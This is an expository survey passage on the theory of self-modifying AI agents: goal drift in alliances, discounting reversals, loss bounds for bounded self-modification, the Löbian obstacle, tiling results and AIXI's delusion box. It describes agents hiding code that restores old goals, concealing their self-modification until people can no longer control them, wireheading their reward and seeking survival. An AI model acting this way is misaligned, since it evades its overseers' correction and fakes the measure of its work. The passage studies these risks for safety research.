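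An agent may have other ways to make a promise credible. It could rely on its reputation, but Miller and colleagues think this works less well for an agent that can rewrite itself, because it could cheat somebody and then regain trust by rewriting itself again. It might instead hand control of the reward to a simple program that pays Alice if she is nice. That would change the agent's behaviour without changing its goal.

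The agent would do best if it could seem to change its goal without really changing it. Other agents will expect this and look for evidence that is hard to fake. The agent might then really change its goal but hide a program in its code that will later restore the old one. Once it had changed, it would no longer want the old goal back, so Miller and colleagues expect it to use resources to search for any such program.

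A series of changes can destroy the original goal even if the agent approves each one. In another story, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal.

Suppose war would leave the universe with 10 clips and 10 tacks, while surrender would leave it with no clips and 30 tacks. Under the shared goal, war is worth 10 and surrender 15, so they surrender. After two changes that it made willingly, the former paperclip maximiser now places negative value on paperclips.

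It could have guarded against this by including in its first rewrite a rule against any later change that would be worse by its original goal. But a thumbtack maximiser would then have had less reason to trust it as an ally, because it would still reject changes based on its old goal.

How much of its goal an agent would trade away depends on its rivals. Miller and colleagues think that an agent far more powerful than all others would keep its goal intact, and that one with a few serious rivals would make some changes. If many equally advanced agents were fighting over resources they needed to survive, each would gain a small advantage by giving up a little more of its goal, until almost nothing was left except what helped it survive. This last claim assumes that the agents can't agree on a limit, which Miller and colleagues aren't sure is true.

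They present this as a challenge to a strong form of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any intelligence can go with nearly any goal in every environment. Their reason is that the goal an agent ends up with would depend on how intelligent it is. They accept the weaker claim that nearly any combination of intelligence and goal can exist in at least one environment. The paper's final title, as given by Häggström (2020), includes the phrase "strong orthogonality thesis".

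Omohundro also describes cases in which an agent gives up part of its goal under pressure. A very poor agent might accept payment to promote an advertiser's products, and a defeated agent might accept a modified goal rather than be destroyed. He considers such cases rare.

### When discounting reverses preferences

An agent's preferences about a given day can also change without any edit to its code, if it discounts the future in the wrong way. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes an agent that uses hyperbolic discounting, dividing the value of a reward by 1 + t, where t is the number of days until the reward arrives. On Tuesday the agent will have to choose between receiving 16 immediately and 30 on Wednesday.

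| Day on which the agent compares them | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16/2 = 8 | 30/3 = 10 |
| Tuesday | 16/1 = 16 | 30/2 = 15 |

On Monday the agent wants to wait for the 30, but on Tuesday it takes the 16. Its preference changes because its formula measures delay from the present, and on Tuesday both rewards are a day closer. The formula itself is the same, and the agent has learned nothing new.

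With a constant discount factor of 0.9, the agent would prefer the 30 on both days. On Monday the two rewards are worth 14.4 and 24.3, and on Tuesday they are worth 16 and 27. Both values grow by the same factor each day, so their order can't change.

Lattimore and Hutter note in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) that many people show the same reversal with money. They prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that if the weight on a reward depends only on how far away it is, the only way to avoid such reversals is to multiply that weight by the same factor for each step of delay.

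Lattimore and Hutter extend his result to agents whose discounting may change with age. They prove that such an agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if its weights on the remaining dates stay proportional to the weights it gave those dates at the start. Similarly, Monday's and Tuesday's utility functions can differ in scale and still represent the same preferences.

If weights depend only on delay, tomorrow's list of weights is today's list shifted by one day. If the two lists must also be proportional, each weight must be the same fraction of the one before it, which is Strotz's result.

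An agent that gives every date equal weight also meets the condition, so this problem doesn't arise for the undiscounted paperclip maximiser. An agent that cares equally about every day until a fixed date, and not at all about later days, meets it too. But an agent that always cares only about the next two steps does not meet it.

Lattimore and Hutter show how badly this can go. In their example, an agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward grows with each step it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. An agent that looks two steps ahead can get 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. It then faces the same kind of choice at every later step, so it waits for ever and gets nothing. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, the agent would wait twice and then collect 3/4, because that plan is worth 0.81 × 3/4, or about 0.61, which is more than any other plan.

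How an agent responds to such reversals depends on whether it foresees them. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) distinguishes three responses. A naive agent makes a new plan at every moment and keeps abandoning the old one. A pre-committed agent forces its future selves to follow the plan it makes now. A sophisticated agent looks for a plan that none of its future selves will want to abandon.

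Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an agent that can rewrite itself could also change its formula to divide by 1 + t + m, where m is the time since the change. If it does this on Monday, on Tuesday m is 1, and it values the two rewards at 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10. It waits for the 30, as it wanted to on Monday. The agent has to edit its utility function to keep its present preferences about the future. Hibbard avoids this case by assuming a constant discount factor, as do Everitt and colleagues.

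Miller and Yampolskiy think that if an AI's utility function emerged unpredictably, it would almost certainly have this problem, because most ways of discounting lead to reversals. That is a weak reason on its own, since we can't tell from a count of possible functions which ones a development process would favour. Access to borrowing and lending also pushes somewhat against reversals, because an agent that can do both at a fixed interest rate will discount money by a constant factor, whatever its other preferences.

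Small departures from constant discounting do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove a limit on how much an agent loses, judged by its original discount weights, when those weights shift slightly from one step to the next. Rounding errors in a discount factor therefore wouldn't make the agent delay for ever.

Even an agent with a serious reversal problem might not repair it at once. Its designers may have locked the utility function, or the agent may find it easier to restrict its future self, for example by leaving it fewer resources. Miller and Yampolskiy also suggest that the agent might wait until people could no longer control it, to avoid revealing that it can rewrite its own goals.

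## Does the goal survive imperfect reasoning and more capable successors?

Theorem 16 covers only perfect maximisers. A real paperclip agent has limited time to think and will sometimes choose a plan that is slightly worse than the best. If it can also replace its own policy, it may pick a slightly worse one, which it then uses to pick the next. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak work out how much damage this could do.

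### Four kinds of imperfection

They use the model from Everitt and colleagues, in which an agent chooses its next policy along with each action. They define four imperfect agents, with a small number ε measuring the size of the error. The table shows the most each agent can lose when ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9. With this γ, a perfect agent could obtain at most 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

| Agent | Imperfection | Largest possible loss |
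|---|---|---|
| ε-optimiser | Its choice may be worth up to ε less than the best one | 0.01 at first, rising to 10 |
| ε-misaligned | Its utility for a step may be wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) = 0.2 |
| ε-ignorant | Its probability for any set of next percepts may be wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) ≈ 1.65 |
| Impatient | Its discount factor is too low | Depends on both discount factors |

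Only the ε-optimiser's loss can grow over time. The other agents maximise perfectly, but with faulty knowledge.

Suppose the designers value coated clips at 1 per step and steel clips at 0.98, while a misaligned agent values both at 0.99. The agent has no reason to prefer either, so it may make steel clips forever, which lowers the value to the designers by 0.02 per step, or 0.2 in total. But the agent still perfectly maximises its own utility function, so it won't adopt a policy that does worse by that function, and its error stays the same size over time.

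Faulty beliefs work the same way. Suppose a factory produces 1 per step until it breaks down for good. One way of running it is safe, and the other has a 2% chance of a breakdown after each step. An agent that thinks both have a 1% chance may choose the risky one, and so lose about 1.5 of the 10 that the safe one is worth. It can keep making this mistake indefinitely, but rewriting itself won't make the mistake worse.

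A loss that doesn't grow can still be very large. Suppose the designers' discount factor is 0.99 and the agent's is 0.9. The agent can either run its factory for seven steps and wreck it, or spend seven steps on repairs and then run it forever. With a factor of 0.9, the first seven steps are worth 5.2 and all later steps together are worth 4.8, so the agent wrecks the factory. With a factor of 0.99, those figures are 6.8 and 93.2. By the designers' standard, the agent loses more than nine tenths of the value it could have had.

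### How a small error can grow

For the ε-optimiser, Tětek and colleagues measure the loss at step t by comparing what the agent could still obtain from that step onwards with what it will actually obtain. They prove that the average loss is never more than the smaller of two numbers:

ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ)

The second number is simply everything there is to lose. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound grows roughly tenfold every 22 steps:

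| Step | Largest possible average loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 66 | 9.42 |
| 67 | 10 |

To prove this, let δ be the loss from step t onwards. At step 1, the agent multiplies this loss by γ^(t−1), so it counts as γ^(t−1)δ. An ε-optimiser's first choice, which includes its choice of successor, can lose at most ε as measured at step 1. So γ^(t−1)δ is at most ε, and δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1).

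An agent can actually perform this badly. For example, suppose an agent gets 1 for each step it runs the factory and 0 for each step it doesn't. Its first policy runs the factory and installs a second policy, which does the same, and so on for 66 steps. The 67th policy shuts the factory, and every later policy keeps it shut. Measured at step 1, the closure reduces discounted utility by 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is less than 0.01, so the first policy qualifies as an ε-optimiser. But by step 67, the closure forfeits all the utility the agent could still have earned.

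An ε-optimiser that couldn't rewrite itself would keep the factory open. At step 67 it would compare its options again and find that closing the factory is 10 worse than keeping it open, and its error at each decision is at most 0.01, so it would not choose to close it. The self-modifying agent never makes that comparison because it has already replaced the policy that would have made it.

### How much the worst case matters

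The bound describes the worst case. An agent reaches it only by choosing a particularly bad series of successors, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will perform this poorly. They study the worst case to find out whether designers can have a guarantee, which they can't without further assumptions.

For some of the other imperfections, Tětek and colleagues also calculate the effect of random errors. A misaligned agent whose utilities are randomly too high or too low by ε can still lose a quarter of the worst-case amount on average, or 0.05 instead of 0.2. They leave the equivalent calculation for the ε-optimiser to future work, so we can't infer a typical rate of decay from the table. A step also has no set duration, so we can't convert sixty-seven steps into a length of time.

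The table's figures are averages over everything that might happen, so they understate how much an agent can lose in an unlikely situation. Suppose a certain percept has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving at step 1. The agent could install a policy that works perfectly unless that percept arrives, in which case it shuts the factory for good. The shutdown would reduce utility by 9 as measured at step 1, but multiplying by its probability gives an expected loss of only 0.009. The agent is still an ε-optimiser, even though it might lose everything at step 2.

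The model also leaves out two possible safeguards. Nobody in it can correct the agent, though in reality the owners might notice that the factory had closed and step in. The agent also has no explicit knowledge of how unreliable its choices are. That knowledge might make it more reluctant to rewrite itself, but Tětek and colleagues point out that its reasoning about its own errors could contain the same errors.

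Whether the loss matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care only about discounted utility, the loss is at most 0.01 and doesn't matter. But if they care about the distant future and added a discount factor only to make planning manageable, the agent will give almost no weight to what they wanted it to protect.

The bound grows more slowly for more patient agents. If the initial error is a thousandth of the attainable total, the bound reaches the whole total at step 67 when γ is 0.9 and at step 689 when γ is 0.99. With no discounting and a fixed end date, a loss at any step would count in full at the start, so by the same proof the bound would stay at ε throughout. But ε would then be the permitted error over the agent's whole future, and an agent planning a thousand years of paperclip production could hardly expect to get within a hundredth of one step's output of the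 best possible total.

### Successors that the agent can't predict

All these results assume that the agent can estimate how well each possible successor will perform. This is hardest when the successor is more capable than the agent. If you could predict every move of a stronger chess program, you could play as well as it does. So its builder has to trust it for other reasons, such as knowing that it searches for winning moves and searches well.

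Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the wider problem. Traditional models place the agent outside its environment, where it can model the environment in full detail and doesn't need to reason about itself. A real agent is part of the world, so its model of the world has to fit inside the world, and it must reason about itself. It isn't clear what would count as self-modification for such an agent. For example, if a paperclip agent persuades its owner to buy a faster processor, this could be seen as rewriting itself or as just acting on its surroundings.

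One response is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2007), which, as Everitt and colleagues describe it, can rewrite any part of its own code at each step, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Suppose a Gödel machine that runs a factory finds a quicker way to schedule deliveries. It searches for a proof that switching is better than not switching, rather than testing the new program for a week. The proof starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its surroundings and its utility function. If the axioms are true, the proof covers situations that no trial would have included.

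The method works well for a change like this one, where the controller can prove facts about the schedules themselves, but it is much harder to apply to the part of the machine that searches for proofs.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be the agent's proof system, meaning its axioms and rules of inference. We would like T to prove that its own proofs are reliable, which means proving "if S is provable in T, then S is true" for every statement S. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that this is impossible for any consistent system that can handle basic arithmetic. If T proves "if S is provable in T, then S is true" for a given S, then T also proves S, so if T proved it for every S, T would prove every statement and be inconsistent.

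So T can prove that its proofs of S are reliable only when it can already prove S. Let S be "0 = 1". If T could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

To prove Löb's theorem, assume that T proves "if S is provable, then S is true". Gödel found a way to construct statements that refer to their own provability, and with it we can write a statement L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S is true". The rest goes as follows:

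1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then S is true" is provable too, because it is equivalent to L. T can also check the proof of L, so "L is provable" is itself provable. From these two statements, T can derive S.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so it proves "if L is provable, then S is provable".
3. By our assumption, T proves "if S is provable, then S is true". Combined with step 2, this gives a proof of "if L is provable, then S is true".
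4. That statement is equivalent to L, so we now have a proof of L.
5. By step 1, T also proves S.

### Why the agent can't approve its own copy

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies this to agents that build other agents. A tiling agent will approve the construction of agents very like itself, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that the most straightforward way to formalise such an agent runs into a difficulty of the kind Gödel discovered, now known as the Löbian obstacle.

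Suppose a paperclip agent performs an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe, meaning it won't destroy any existing clips. The agent wants to build a successor with the same rule and the same T, but a faster processor. The successor will find plans the agent hasn't thought of, so the agent can't check them one by one. Instead, it reasons, "My successor will do only what it has proved to be safe, so whatever it does will be safe."

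To trust a successor that acts only when it can prove an action safe, the agent needs to know that if an action is provably safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, the agent's formal theory T proves this about a particular action only if T already proves that the action is safe. The agent would therefore have to prove for itself that everything the successor might do is safe, and would gain little from having a cleverer successor.

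This argument doesn't depend on the processor. The agent can't approve even an exact copy of itself in this way, although an outside observer who trusts the agent has every reason to trust the copy. The problem is more serious than the familiar one that some safe designs have no proof of safety. An agent could tolerate missing a few good designs, but the Löbian obstacle affects every successor that acts on proofs in T.

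A Gödel machine would seem to face the same obstacle if it tried to replace its proof search with a better one. Limiting the agent to proofs that a real computer could complete doesn't help much, because a version of Löb's theorem applies to reasoners with limited resources.

The obstacle doesn't give the agent a reason to change its goal. An agent that refused to build anything it couldn't prove safe might keep the same goal forever, but it would be stuck with the reasoning ability it started with. The question is then whether an agent with a fixed goal can become more capable.

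### Weaker proof systems down the chain

The agent can approve a successor whose proof system is weaker than its own. Suppose T₁ is a system T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, because the agent's axioms now include the step its reasoning was missing, that T₀'s proofs can be trusted. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, since T₁ doesn't include the same assumption about its own proofs.

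An agent that starts with T₁₀ can thus approve a successor with T₉, which can approve one with T₈. No agent has to foresee its successor's actions. But after ten handovers the chain reaches an agent with T₀, which can't approve any successor that acts on proofs in T₀.

Starting with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ would delay this for a very long time. Agents still could not approve exact copies of themselves, and each successor would have fewer axioms than its predecessor. A faster machine with fewer axioms might well find more good plans in practice, but it is a strange way to become more intelligent if each generation can prove less in principle.

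### Trust without proof

The obstacle arises because the agent demands certainty, which an expected-utility maximiser doesn't need. Suppose the paperclip agent expects to make 10 million clips on its own. A successor would make 20 million if its plans are sound and none otherwise, and the agent thinks they have a 98% chance of being sound. The agent expects 19.6 million clips from building the successor, so it builds it without a proof.

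Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Abram Demski, who worked on tiling at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has since lost interest in the proof-based approach. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), he expects results about probability to be strong enough and to have solutions that look less suspicious.

But removing the obstacle doesn't show that such an agent would trust its successors. That requires a model in which an agent assigns probabilities to claims about its own reasoning, and probability theory had much weaker tools for self-reference than logic did. Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein built such a model using reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that an agent can ask about the output of any computation, including computations that consult the oracle themselves. With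 its help, agents can form consistent beliefs about one another. No physical computer could do what the oracle does, though. The oracle also removes the difficulty that a more capable successor presents, because, as Demski observes, it is easy to trust somebody if you can foresee everything they will do.

### Tiling theorems for expected utility

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove initial results for expected-utility maximisers that don't use an oracle. They treat an agent at each decision as a separate party, and say that one party trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A design tiles if the agent's earlier selves trust its later ones.

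An agent can fail this test without any change in its goal. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay expects to gain 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that considers only the outcomes still possible refuses. If that agent could rewrite itself before the toss, it would keep its goal of making money but change how it makes decisions, so that it would pay on heads.

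Demski and colleagues therefore study updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. It pays the $10, much as a resolute agent sticks to its plan after a coin toss, so it does not need to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, as long as its utility depends only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. Any robot that would rewire its own circuits could instead pretend to do so and then act exactly as the rewired robot would have. The two policies are equally good, so the robot gains nothing by really rewiring itself. The assumption about utility fails if others respond to the agent's code as well as its behaviour, as in cases where Miller and colleagues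 thought an agent would gain by visibly changing its utility function.

Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this result. An agent that has planned its response to every possible observation never has to trust a later self, because it has already made all the decisions, but no real agent could plan that far ahead.

In Dai's original version, the agent chooses one action at a time and may be unsure what it will do on other occasions. This is more realistic, but the agent can fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it is 80% sure that it presses red on the other occasion, pressing red has an expected value of 0.8 × $5 = $4 and pressing green 0.2 × $10 = $2. It therefore presses red both times and gets $5 instead of $10, so an agent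 like this would have good reason to modify itself.

The main theorem in *Understanding Trust* rules out such cases by assumption and shows that the agent then never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent doesn't know what its later selves will do, only that they will choose by the same rule it does. An agent would need this kind of trust in a more capable successor, but the theorem also relies on the strong assumptions that each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and can't force the agent into further modifications.

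The agent must also not underestimate its later decisions. It must expect at least as much utility from "whatever turns out to be best" as it would from the best option if it knew which one that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The theorem doesn't cover an agent whose estimates are slightly too low, and the example of the factory that closes at step 67 is a reason not to assume that small errors are harmless.

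They expect that future theorems could relax the limits on self-modification, but not remove them for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

### Logical induction

A more realistic theory would have to cover an agent that hasn't worked out all the consequences of what it knows. You may know everything needed to calculate the trillionth decimal digit of π and still not know what it is. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this kind of ignorance, because it assigns probability 1 to whatever follows from what you know. Similarly, an agent may have its successor's complete source code and still not know what the successor will do, because it can't run the program fast enough.

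In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It might give each possible value of an uncalculated digit of π a probability of about 0.1, then revise these probabilities as the calculation proceeds. A perfect reasoner would never accept a set of bets that was certain to lose money, but a logical inductor may accept such a set if it is hard enough to find. The method also allows some kinds of reasoning about oneself that an agent needs to trust a successor.

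Demski mentions a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction, and thinks this area has the clearest open problems. Demski and colleagues explain the obstacles to a better result.

An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to at the outset. If its beliefs come from a logical inductor, the earliest ones can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to reason. If it stuck to commitments based on those beliefs, it would ignore what it has worked out since. Demski and colleagues want the agent to use those later conclusions unless it has a good reason not to, as when a predictor is about to ask it for $10. They don't yet have conditions that would guarantee this.

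Another problem is the size of the agent's belief states. As the agent thinks, its beliefs change even if it observes nothing new, so its policy has to specify what to do in each possible belief state. To compare policies, it needs probabilities for those states. But at any time it has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement describing its belief state would have to list all of those probabilities, making it far longer than any of the statements it has assigned probabilities to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification of logical induction that deals with this. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions would be enough for a tiling theorem, though they expect the theorem would still be "woefully unrealistic".

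Progress has been slow partly because so few people work on the problem. In November 2024, Demski knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling in the past and was still doing so. He thought it would be a long time before the theorems yielded practical advice that wasn't obvious.

He also suspects that solving these problems completely might reveal little about how people could come to trust an AI, because the solution would mainly concern an AI whose values are already precisely defined. A paperclip maximiser is supposed to be such an AI, so the theorems are more relevant to it than to most systems people want to build. They still assume that the utility function keeps referring to the same thing as each successor learns more about the world.

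Designers might try to avoid the problem by not letting the agent rewrite its most basic parts. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* suggests a system that can change what it has learned but not its learning algorithm. It could become very capable without ever having to approve a new learning algorithm. Demski replies that if we don't understand the algorithms such a system learns, we can't rule out that some of them are agents with their own views on self-improvement.

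## Can "make paperclips" be written as a utility function about the world?

The paperclip agents so far have had utility functions that took in the number of paperclips. A real machine would have to work out that number from percepts such as camera images, the reading on a counter beside the conveyor belt and a stock figure that a clerk types in each evening. The counter shows 10 million if the factory has made 10 million clips, but also if somebody has turned the dial to that figure. A utility function that takes the reading as its input gives both cases the same score.

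### AIXI and its reward

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent, AIXI, has this problem in its purest form. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, defined its utility as the sum of its future rewards, which he called credits. AIXI assumes only that some computer program could produce its percepts in response to its actions. It treats every such program as a hypothesis about the world and gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses count for more. It then chooses each action as follows:

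1. It discards every program that would not have produced the percepts it has received so far.
2. For each possible action, it uses the weights of the remaining programs to work out the probability of each next percept.
3. It calculates the average total of future reward after each action, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step.
4. It takes the action with the highest average.

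The reward is a number that arrives as part of each percept. Suppose only two programs remain and AIXI looks one step ahead. A 10-bit program predicts a reward of 0.8 for running the clip press and 0.1 for doing nothing. A 12-bit program predicts 0 for running the press and 1 for doing nothing. The shorter program has four times the weight, so its probability is 0.8. Running the press has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.64, and doing nothing has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28, so AIXI runs the press. If it then receives 0.8, it discards the 12-bit program.

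No computer could run AIXI in full, but it gives theorists a precise agent to reason about. Suppose its designers want paperclips and wire the paperclip counter to its reward input. A program that accurately predicts the rewards may well contain something that corresponds to the press and the clips, but AIXI uses only the predicted rewards. It is therefore indifferent between making a clip and pushing the counter's lever directly if both would bring the same rewards, and it pushes the lever if that is quicker.

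### The delusion box

According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau (2011) made the argument more formal in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagine a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. With each action, the agent can also send the box a program that rewrites the signals coming from the world.

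Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the existence of the box, and r the average reward it expects from honest work if there is one. Using the box brings a reward of 1 at every step if the box exists, so it is worth at least P per step. Honest work is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, even if we generously assume that it would earn a perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time that:

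P > 1/(2 − r)

The threshold is about 0.71 if honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, and about 0.91 if it earns 0.9. Doing the job well therefore delays the switch, but as long as honest work earns less than the maximum reward, an agent that keeps exploring can become sure enough to switch. Ring and Orseau present this as an argument, not a rigorous theorem, and they assume that the agent has already explored enough to find the box.

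They consider four agents, which differ in where their utility comes from:

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its percepts | Sets every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as success | Shows itself the shortest sequence that counts |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct guesses about its next observation | Shows itself something predictable |
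| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out hypotheses | Avoids constant use, because its own output teaches it little |

An agent whose goal is to see paperclips through its camera is a goal-seeking agent in this sense, and it could achieve that goal by holding a photograph of paperclips in front of the lens.

Wireheading means raising the measured score by interfering with the signal instead of achieving what the score was meant to measure. *Model-based Utility Functions* traces the name to experiments in which rats neglected to eat to keep activating a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. Wireheading differs from rewriting the utility function, because the agent with the box keeps its utility function and maximises it perfectly. Ring and Orseau remark that even a Gödel machine, despite its proofs, would use the box.

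A wireheaded agent isn't necessarily harmless. A reward-seeking agent only has to alter its reward, so it can still observe the rest of the world accurately. Ring and Orseau argue that if the world can also damage the agent's code, the best reward-seeking agent will, under some conditions, behave exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. Such an agent could be a stable expected-utility maximiser with a fixed goal, but that goal would be reward, not paperclips. It would value the factory only as a possible source of parts for repairing itself.

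### Utility over a learned model

Hibbard's remedy, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, is to calculate utility in two steps. The agent first uses its history of actions and observations to infer a model of its environment. It then applies its utility function to the states of things inside the model. If h is the history, q the model and z a possible history of the model's hidden states, the utility is:

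u(h) = the sum, over every z, of P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Suppose the model includes a warehouse that the agent can't see into. If the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the warehouse holds 10 million clips and a 10% chance that it is empty, it values the stock at 9 million.

Tampering doesn't help because the model accounts for the agent's own actions. If the agent turns the counter's dial to 20 million, it knows that it did so, and the new reading is no evidence of more clips. More generally, an agent with consistent beliefs can't expect to raise its estimate just by changing what it will see. Suppose it thinks the warehouse is equally likely to hold 10 million clips or none, so its estimate is 5 million. Looking inside will change the estimate to 10 million or zero with equal probability, which still averages 5 million. Covering the camera with a photograph also leaves the estimate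 at 5 million, but unlike looking inside, it won't help the agent decide what to make next.

Hibbard's own example has three switches that run through a repeating pattern, usually of seven steps. At each step there is a 1% chance that one switch goes the wrong way and disturbs the pattern. The agent sees two of the switches and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the position of the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, but then it can no longer tell when the pattern has been disturbed, which is more likely than not to happen within 69 steps. The agent foresees that its guesses would get worse, so it leaves its observations alone.

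Hibbard acknowledges that this is a demonstration by example, and he doesn't prove that all agents of some broad type will avoid deluding themselves. He also notes that if the world were perfectly predictable, the agent would stop valuing observations once it had learned an accurate model. The model also has to be accurate. In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, for whom the inaccurate model is a more urgent problem than wireheading.

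The harder problem is that the designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard has them write a specification, such as "the variable that the agent doesn't observe", which the agent later matches to something in the model. That works with three switches, but in a richer model the specification might match several things or nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard suggests that designers could specify real objects with text, images, sounds or mathematical descriptions, and assumes the agent comes with an algorithm for matching them. For a paperclip maximiser, that algorithm would largely determine what counts as a paperclip.

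### Universal agents with other goals

The agent still calculates Hibbard's utility from its history, so in principle that utility could replace the reward in an agent like AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) provide much of the mathematics for this in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where they extend AIXI to any continuous utility function over histories and prove that a best policy exists. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if a long enough initial part of any history determines the utility to within whatever margin we choose.

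They show that some condition of this kind is necessary with an example like Lattimore and Hutter's, in which the agent gets a single reward that grows towards 1 the longer it waits. Without discounting, waiting one more step is always better, but waiting for ever earns nothing, so no policy is best. An undiscounted total of clip-seconds with no end date isn't continuous either, so the theorem doesn't cover LessWrong's paperclip maximiser.

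Wyeth and Hutter also have to decide what utility to assign to a history that ends. Some of AIXI's programs produce percepts for a while and then stop, and there is no general way to identify and remove these programs. We can interpret the end of the percepts as the agent's death, or only as the point where the hypothesis makes no further predictions.

The interpretation can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, a safe action always earns 1, while a risky action earns 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the end of the history means death and no further reward, always choosing the risky action is worth only 2/3. If the agent instead treats the missing predictions as ignorance and assumes the lowest reward the environment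 ever gives, 1 per step, the risky policy is worth 4/3 and the agent prefers it.

A paperclip maximiser would need yet another way to value histories that end in its destruction, because its clips would still exist. In Wyeth and Hutter's framework, designers can assign such a history any utility they like, including an estimate of the clips left behind. But someone still has to supply the function that estimates the number of clips from a history of actions and percepts.

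### When carbon atoms turn out to have parts

Yudkowsky's diamond maximiser is an attempt to isolate this problem. The task is to describe a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given all the computing power it needs. Diamond is simpler to define than paperclips. *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons. It measures diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, multiplied by the time they stay bonded.

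Nobody knows how to write the program, even in a simplified version where the computer is separate from the rest of the world. The wiki page *ontology identification* explains why AIXI's design doesn't help. We know what the inputs and outputs of AIXI's programs mean, because they have to match its actions and percepts, but the computation between them could take any form. A program might predict the camera's images perfectly by simulating every atom in the room, but we wouldn't know how it represented an atom or where to look for the diamonds.

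We could try to solve this by restricting the hypotheses the agent considers. Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build an agent that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms, in which a carbon atom is an object of type 6. Its utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others. This function is clear, and it refers to something in every universe the agent considers.

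Then the agent observes the results of experiments in nuclear physics. It can't conclude that atoms have parts, because it has no such hypothesis. Its simplest explanation is that a gigantic computer, made of indivisible atoms, simulates nuclear and quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent now tries to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe that contains the computer. Nobody can predict what it would do in our universe, but it would have no particular reason to make diamonds here.

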